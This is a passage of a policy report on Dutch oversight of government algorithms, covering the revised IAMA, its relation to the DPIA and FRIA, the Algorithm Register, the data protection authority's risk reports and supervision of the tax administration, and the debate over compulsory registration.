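Gerards and colleagues streamlined the IAMA in response to users' comments and aligned it with Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Part 1 now has four groups of questions instead of five, and Part 3 has five instead of at least seven. Symbols mark the questions that matter for a FRIA. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed with version 1.

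The new explanatory document also addresses a weakness that Blijden and colleagues found. Version 1 did not explain bias, and some teams thought the question about it referred to data quality, while others thought it meant the choice of indicators or discrimination. Version 2 gives examples, such as an algorithm that uses career breaks to estimate the risk of disability and therefore gives higher scores to women who took maternity leave.

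Gerards and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance who will oversee the action points from an IAMA and keep the document up to date. This is only advice, however. Blijden and colleagues found in 2026 that it was not always clear how organisations should use an IAMA's results in their decisions, so the weakness that Rotterdam identified in 2023 persisted elsewhere.

Users of version 1 also wanted a short preliminary test to show when an IAMA is needed, and Blijden and colleagues recommended that BZK develop one. Rotterdam's experience suggests that the test's wording will matter. The city already used a brief risk form to decide which algorithms needed an IAMA. A May 2022 presentation among Zuid-Holland's documents describes four questions, and a "yes" or "perhaps" to any of them led to an assessment. A year later, Wieringa and colleagues found that the form left too much room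 for interpretation.

### How it differs from a DPIA and a FRIA

| | IAMA | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | No general legal duty; ministries agreed to use it or something comparable for new high-risk AI | Organisations whose processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Public bodies and private providers of public services that use certain high-risk AI, and users of certain systems that assess people's financial risks |
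| When | Ideally before use, while the design can still change | Before the processing starts | Before use, under a duty that starts in December 2027 |
| Subject | All fundamental rights, and the algorithm's purpose, technology and organisation | Risks from processing personal data | Risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected, including risks unrelated to personal data |
| Who receives the result | The organisation's own decision-makers | The organisation, which must consult the AP if a high risk remains | The supervisor, which will be the AP for most high-risk systems |

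An organisation may need all three for one system. It can reuse text between them, such as the description of the goal, but a DPIA alone would leave out much of the invented case, including whether a wrongly selected household can challenge a decision.

An IAMA can supply most of the content of a FRIA. Article 27 requires a description of the process, the period and frequency of use, the groups affected, the specific risks of harm, human oversight, and the measures to take if a risk materialises, including complaint procedures. Gerards and colleagues place these elements mainly in Part 3, with the system's intended purpose in Part 1.

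Because of this division, an organisation could use the first three parts to collect everything on Article 27's list without finishing the rights test in Part 4. That test requires more than the FRIA, because the team must weigh alternatives and decide whether the infringement is justified.

Completing an IAMA does not by itself fulfil the legal duty, because the organisation must also report to the supervisor. No official template existed when Gerards and colleagues wrote version 2. By August 2026, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026), the AP was preparing a pilot with a European template. At the same time, the AP published guidance and urged public bodies, and companies in sectors such as public transport and care, to start practising. Pilot participants could try the template and get the AP's feedback on their approach. Registration was open until September 21.

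### A motion without a law, and assessments without readers

In 2022 the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion asking the government to make an IAMA compulsory before organisations use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. That July, an adviser in Zuid-Holland told colleagues that the province would have to prepare for this. No general legal duty has followed. In a letter of December 2025, the government wrote that public bodies are themselves responsible for assessing the impact on fundamental rights (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

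The FRIA will not close this gap, because it applies only to high-risk AI. A municipality that selects welfare files with a fixed list of rules may therefore have to do a DPIA but neither an IAMA nor a FRIA, even though the motion clearly covers its algorithm.

The government also promised the upper house in March 2023 that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI. BZK encourages them to publish through the Algorithm Register, but an entry normally gives only the assessment's name, and the ADR found that field empty in two thirds of the entries it audited. The answers, action points and decision to accept any remaining risks usually stay inside the organisation. Blijden and colleagues found organisations very reluctant to share their IAMAs, some of which contain confidential information. The researchers obtained the ten they studied on condition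 that nobody could identify the organisations, and BZK itself did not see them.

Gerards and colleagues advise teams to prepare for publication by replacing references to internal documents with text that outside readers can follow. They also treat the register as one of several ways to inform people, alongside information evenings and explanations in individual decisions. In the assessments that Blijden and colleagues read, several teams answered the question about communication simply by saying that they would publish the algorithm in the register, often without considering how the people affected would hear about it.

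## What the data protection authority supervises and what its risk reports say

The AP currently uses the Algorithm Register as a source of information on the risks that public bodies see in their algorithms. It does not run the register or approve its entries, and it does not check for missing entries because the law does not require registration. In December 2023 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties described such checks as a possible new task for supervisors if registration became compulsory.

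### One authority with three roles

| Role | Basis | What the AP can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, through the DCA | A coalition agreement; the work began in January 2023 | Identify risks, bring supervisors together and explain rules |
| Privacy enforcement | The GDPR | Issue warnings, stop the processing of personal data and impose fines |
| AI Act supervision | A Dutch implementing law, still a draft in spring 2026 | Supervise banned practices, transparency rules and most high-risk AI |

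The DCA looks for risks that cross sectors, because most Dutch supervisors work within one sector or area of law. The consumer authority ACM can still act when a company misleads customers with an algorithm, and the digital infrastructure inspectorate RDI can still check algorithms that keep telecom networks stable. They and other supervisors meet in an Algorithm and AI Chamber, which had met more than ten times by February 2025, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*. The DCA also gives guidance and helped BZK list the legal norms for the first version of the Algoritmekader.

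The DCA did not open its own complaints desk because experts had warned that a new one might lead to a surplus. BZK and the AP agreed that the DCA would instead map the existing desks and check whether people could find them. The DCA's budget was to grow from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million a year from 2026.

The AP also looks for risks outside government. In October 2026 it reported on a sample of debt collection agencies, some of which use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt or to search social media for information on debtors. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) quotes AP board member Katja Mur, who warned that AI can make mistakes with serious consequences for people in debt.

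The AP's powers to intervene come from the GDPR and predate the DCA. The AP has applied them in a case about DUO, the student finance agency, which used an algorithm to look for fraud. These powers cover simple selection rules as well as AI, but only where an organisation processes personal data.

The AP's role under the AI Act is not yet complete. The government has named the AP, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and several other bodies as authorities for protecting fundamental rights under the act, but the general division of supervision needs a Dutch law. *The EU AI Act in the Netherlands* (2026), a compliance company's guide, reports that a public consultation on the draft law ran from April 20 to June 1, 2026. The draft divides supervision among ten authorities, with the AP and the RDI as coordinators. After a consultation, a Dutch bill still has to pass the Council of State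 and both houses of parliament. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) still described AI supervision as a future task for the AP in September, so the law had very probably not passed by then.

### How the AP makes a RAN

The DCA published the first RAN in July 2023 and planned two editions a year, in Dutch and English. It collects information from other supervisors, researchers, civil rights groups and companies, and adds its own research. The sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), appeared in February 2026. In one study, the AP gave four chatbots profiles of voters who matched particular parties and asked for voting advice. The chatbots sent most left-wing profiles to one party and most right-wing profiles to another, and almost never recommended a party in the centre.

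Edition 6 also has chapters on systemic risks and on AI in recruitment, so government algorithms are only part of its subject. Its summary table rates the whole country on nine "control pillars", using a four-step scale: on course, needs attention, needs heightened attention and insufficient progress.

| Control pillar | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
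| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Rules and powers for supervising AI | Attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable, harmonised standards for AI | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
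| Insight into incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

The ratings are the AP's own judgement, and they cover companies as well as government. The AP also expects more each year as AI spreads, so a pillar can keep the same rating while organisations improve. The AP publishes two editions a year, so the ratings from February 2026 may be out of date.

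The rating for supervision fell fastest. In February 2025, the *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) still rated it "on course", but a year later it had the lowest rating on the scale. The AP blamed the missing implementing law and the lack of funding.

The AP rated registration as "needs heightened attention" in its February 2025 risk report and as "insufficient progress" in the next two editions, although the register was growing quickly. It objects partly to what organisations register. Between June and December 2025, almost 20 percent of new or amended entries concerned secure e-mail or software that anonymises documents. Only 15 percent concerned core municipal tasks in welfare and care, where an algorithm is more likely to affect someone's income or support. Many municipal organisations had registered nothing.

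The AP also compared the register with the ministries' inventory for the AI Act, which contained 370 algorithms. Ministries and their agencies had 199 algorithms in the register in July 2025 and 232 in November. The November difference of 138 between the inventory and the register is only a rough measure of what was missing, because the two lists need not cover the same algorithms.

But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also saw improvement. The police had registered CATCH, their facial recognition system, and CAS, which predicts where crime is likely. The Child Care and Protection Board had registered a system that estimates whether young sex offenders will reoffend. These are among the most intrusive algorithms in government, but in a count of entries each counts as one, just as an e-mail filter does.

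### What the AP asked of the cabinet

Edition 6 appeared as a new cabinet was about to take over, and the AP addressed three requests to it:

- pass the AI Act implementing law quickly and fund supervision permanently
- keep attention on responsible use while the government expands its use of AI, including the skills of civil servants and access for people who struggle with digital services
- make algorithm registration compulsory and put this in the coalition agreement

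The funding request was partly for the AP itself, which had no money yet for its AI Act preparations in 2026. The AP warned that without money and powers, supervisors could not explain the new rules properly or open the planned "sandbox", where AI providers can get help with compliance.

A RAN does not bind the cabinet. In the August 2025 response to edition 4, state secretary Van Marum agreed to take European AI standards into account in the Algoritmekader, and pointed out that it already contained examples of the maturity models the AP had recommended. On registration, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties wrote only that Van Marum was exploring whether to make it compulsory. Nineteen days later, Van Marum decided against compulsory registration for the time being.

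### From advice to practice: automated risk selection

The AP's advice on automated risk selection had more effect. Article 22 of the GDPR in principle forbids decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Dutch law makes an exception for some automated decisions, but not for those that rely solely on profiling. If selecting a person for a check already counted as a decision, the tax administration would need a specific law for tools that profile people. The government's lawyers thought in 2024 that it probably did, and the finance ministry asked the AP for advice.

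The AP replied on October 10, 2024. In its view, risk selection is not a fully automated decision if it only determines which files staff will handle and any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. In that case, no specific law is needed if the organisation meets five conditions. The cabinet adopted the advice for the whole government that December, and BZK added it to the Algoritmekader.

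The Network of Public Service Providers (NPD), an association of about 80 agencies, then commissioned a study from the research firm Pro Facto and the consultancy Hooghiemstra en Partners. The study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), examined how agencies dealt with the conditions. The last row of the table below comes from BZK's summary of the study.

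| The AP's condition | What the agencies reported |
|---|---|
| Investigate and prevent discrimination beforehand | They had generally not made this an explicit part of developing and managing their tools |
| Test for discrimination periodically | All those interviewed reviewed their tools, but some checked only the technology, and most had no explicit test for indirect discrimination |
| Allow legal effects only after meaningful human intervention | Many saw no link between the selection and the later assessment of a file |
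| Cause no other significant effects | Nobody reported automatically storing or sharing the results, but older tools may select the same people repeatedly |
| Let people know about the selection when a decision follows | Decisions did not mention it, though some agencies were working on this |

The evidence is limited. Of the 86 members approached, 50 answered the question of whether they used such tools. Eleven did, 34 did not and five did not know. Only 36 completed the questionnaire. The researchers also interviewed staff of 11 agencies, but did not examine the tools in operation.

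In its June 2026 letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (BZK) still concluded that meaningful human intervention always took place in the practice studied, which is what the agencies had told the researchers. One agency, however, also investigates randomly chosen cases, because staff who see only offenders may start to believe that people in general are inclined to break the rules. If selection affects staff in this way, a human reviewer is a weaker safeguard than the agencies assume.

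Some lawyers dispute the advice itself. Drouen and colleagues cite Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani, who argue that case law better supports the opposite view, that the selection is itself an automated decision if it affects someone significantly. The AP replied to another critic, Çapkurt, that it had analysed the specific case of income tax assessments and that its conditions took fundamental rights into account. If a court sided with the critics, even an agency that met all five conditions would lack the specific law it needs. BZK has promised research into whether such a law would protect people better.

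The agencies accept the conditions but want time. In the NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), they argued that public services cannot do without selection tools and that extra rules could make the tools unworkable. They also asked how to inform people, which could mean anything from referring them to a privacy statement to giving a detailed explanation in each decision. Most of the tools they described are simple decision trees, so the AI Act may never cover them. For these tools, the GDPR, discrimination law and the AP's conditions matter most.

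### The tax administration fails ten of twelve checks

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has supervised the tax administration more intensively since April 2024, according to *Toezicht AP* (2026), a letter setting out the AP's plans for the year. The tax administration has more than a hundred selection models, some of which pick tax returns for closer checks.

In 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) asked how the service had chosen the criteria in these models. It found that for more than half of the models, the justification was general experience or was missing from the records. The service had carried out a DPIA or similar privacy test for only a small share of the models, and for some it did not know whether a person was involved. The AP urgently requested a plan to make all the models comply with the law. The tax administration aimed to finish testing the models with the greatest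 potential risks by the end of 2026 and to fix any defects afterwards.

On November 11, 2026, before that deadline, the AP announced that the tax administration had failed ten of twelve checks. The checks covered data protection as a whole, so most did not concern algorithms. Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026) reports two problems that did involve algorithms: the service could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. The service also kept inadequate records of which employees viewed which data.

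Employees may have looked at the files even though the organisation "could not demonstrate" it, but the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the organisation. The AP asked for evidence, whereas Drouen and colleagues had relied on interviews. The AP's finding concerns one organisation and reveals little about the others, but it shows that BZK's statement about human intervention needs checking agency by agency.

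The AP obtained its 2025 findings through a request for information and talks with the service, and did not need a register entry. It can investigate an algorithm whether or not the organisation has published it. But the AP, a journalist or a resident could learn from the register about an algorithm previously unknown outside the organisation.

Enforcement is also slow. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the AP had already fined the tax administration several times, and that a spokesperson said it would take another few years to get data protection in order everywhere.

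### Should registration be compulsory?

In its first RAN, in July 2023, the AP recommended compulsory registration of high-risk applications. Van Marum rejected a legal duty as premature in September 2025. By then, the register had grown by nearly half in eight months without such a duty. Van Marum preferred to rely on the planned audits against the Algoritmekader, with municipal councils and supervisors such as the AP acting on the results.

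The auditable version of the framework did not exist yet, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) had found that local councils were a weak foundation. For the third edition of its *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), the AP surveyed 85 municipal organisations, many of which had only a limited view of how many algorithms they used. Some regarded algorithms as an internal matter of efficiency and did not think it obvious that the council should be involved.

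Fewer than one in ten of the local audit offices that investigate on a council's behalf had examined algorithms in the previous five years. More than half of the 35 offices in the study thought they had the expertise, but many could afford only one or two investigations a year on any subject, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported. Councillors said that they lacked knowledge and that the subject was not a priority. Councils may have improved since 2024. A clear audit statement would help them, but an auditor also needs a complete list of algorithms to start from.

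Van Marum also wrote that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties named the DCA in the same letter, but the DCA has no power to require or correct entries.

In February 2026 the AP said public organisations should soon be required to register certain types of algorithms. It believed this would increase the number of entries and improve their quality. It complained that the government had missed two chances in the second half of 2025: Van Marum's decision, and a consultation on algorithmic decisions that ended without concrete steps.

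The low number of entries is a strong argument for a legal duty to register. After three years of encouragement, many municipal organisations had no entries, and Dienst Toeslagen had still not registered "Persoonlijk begeleiden" in December 2026, although it had planned to. With a legal duty, a supervisor or a court could hold organisations to account for not registering.

The argument about quality is weaker. Organisations usually have a legal duty to carry out a DPIA before using a selection model, yet the tax administration did so for only a few of its models, even after the childcare benefits scandal. Without checks, organisations could also comply poorly with a registration duty, producing more entries with the gaps that the ADR found. The law would also need to define clearly what organisations must register, since some agencies do not know whether they use risk selection.

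The current cabinet has not committed to making registration mandatory. In the letter of June 2026, Van Marum's successor, Eric van der Burg, listed filling the register as part of the government's ongoing work but did not announce an obligation. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties was still studying algorithmic decisions and a possible change to the General Administrative Law Act, and promised parliament an update in October 2026.

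### Less money for a growing task

If parliament made registration compulsory and asked the AP to enforce it, this would add to the AP's work under the AI Act. The AP's budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million (about 5 percent) less than in 2026. The cut is smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but larger ones follow from 2028, and by 2030 the budget falls to €49.4 million. Monterie reported that the AP says it needs €100 million.

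The AP's ordinary work is also growing. In 2025 the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible privacy violations, 75 percent more than the year before (Monterie, 2026, *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). It already struggles to handle complaints on time.
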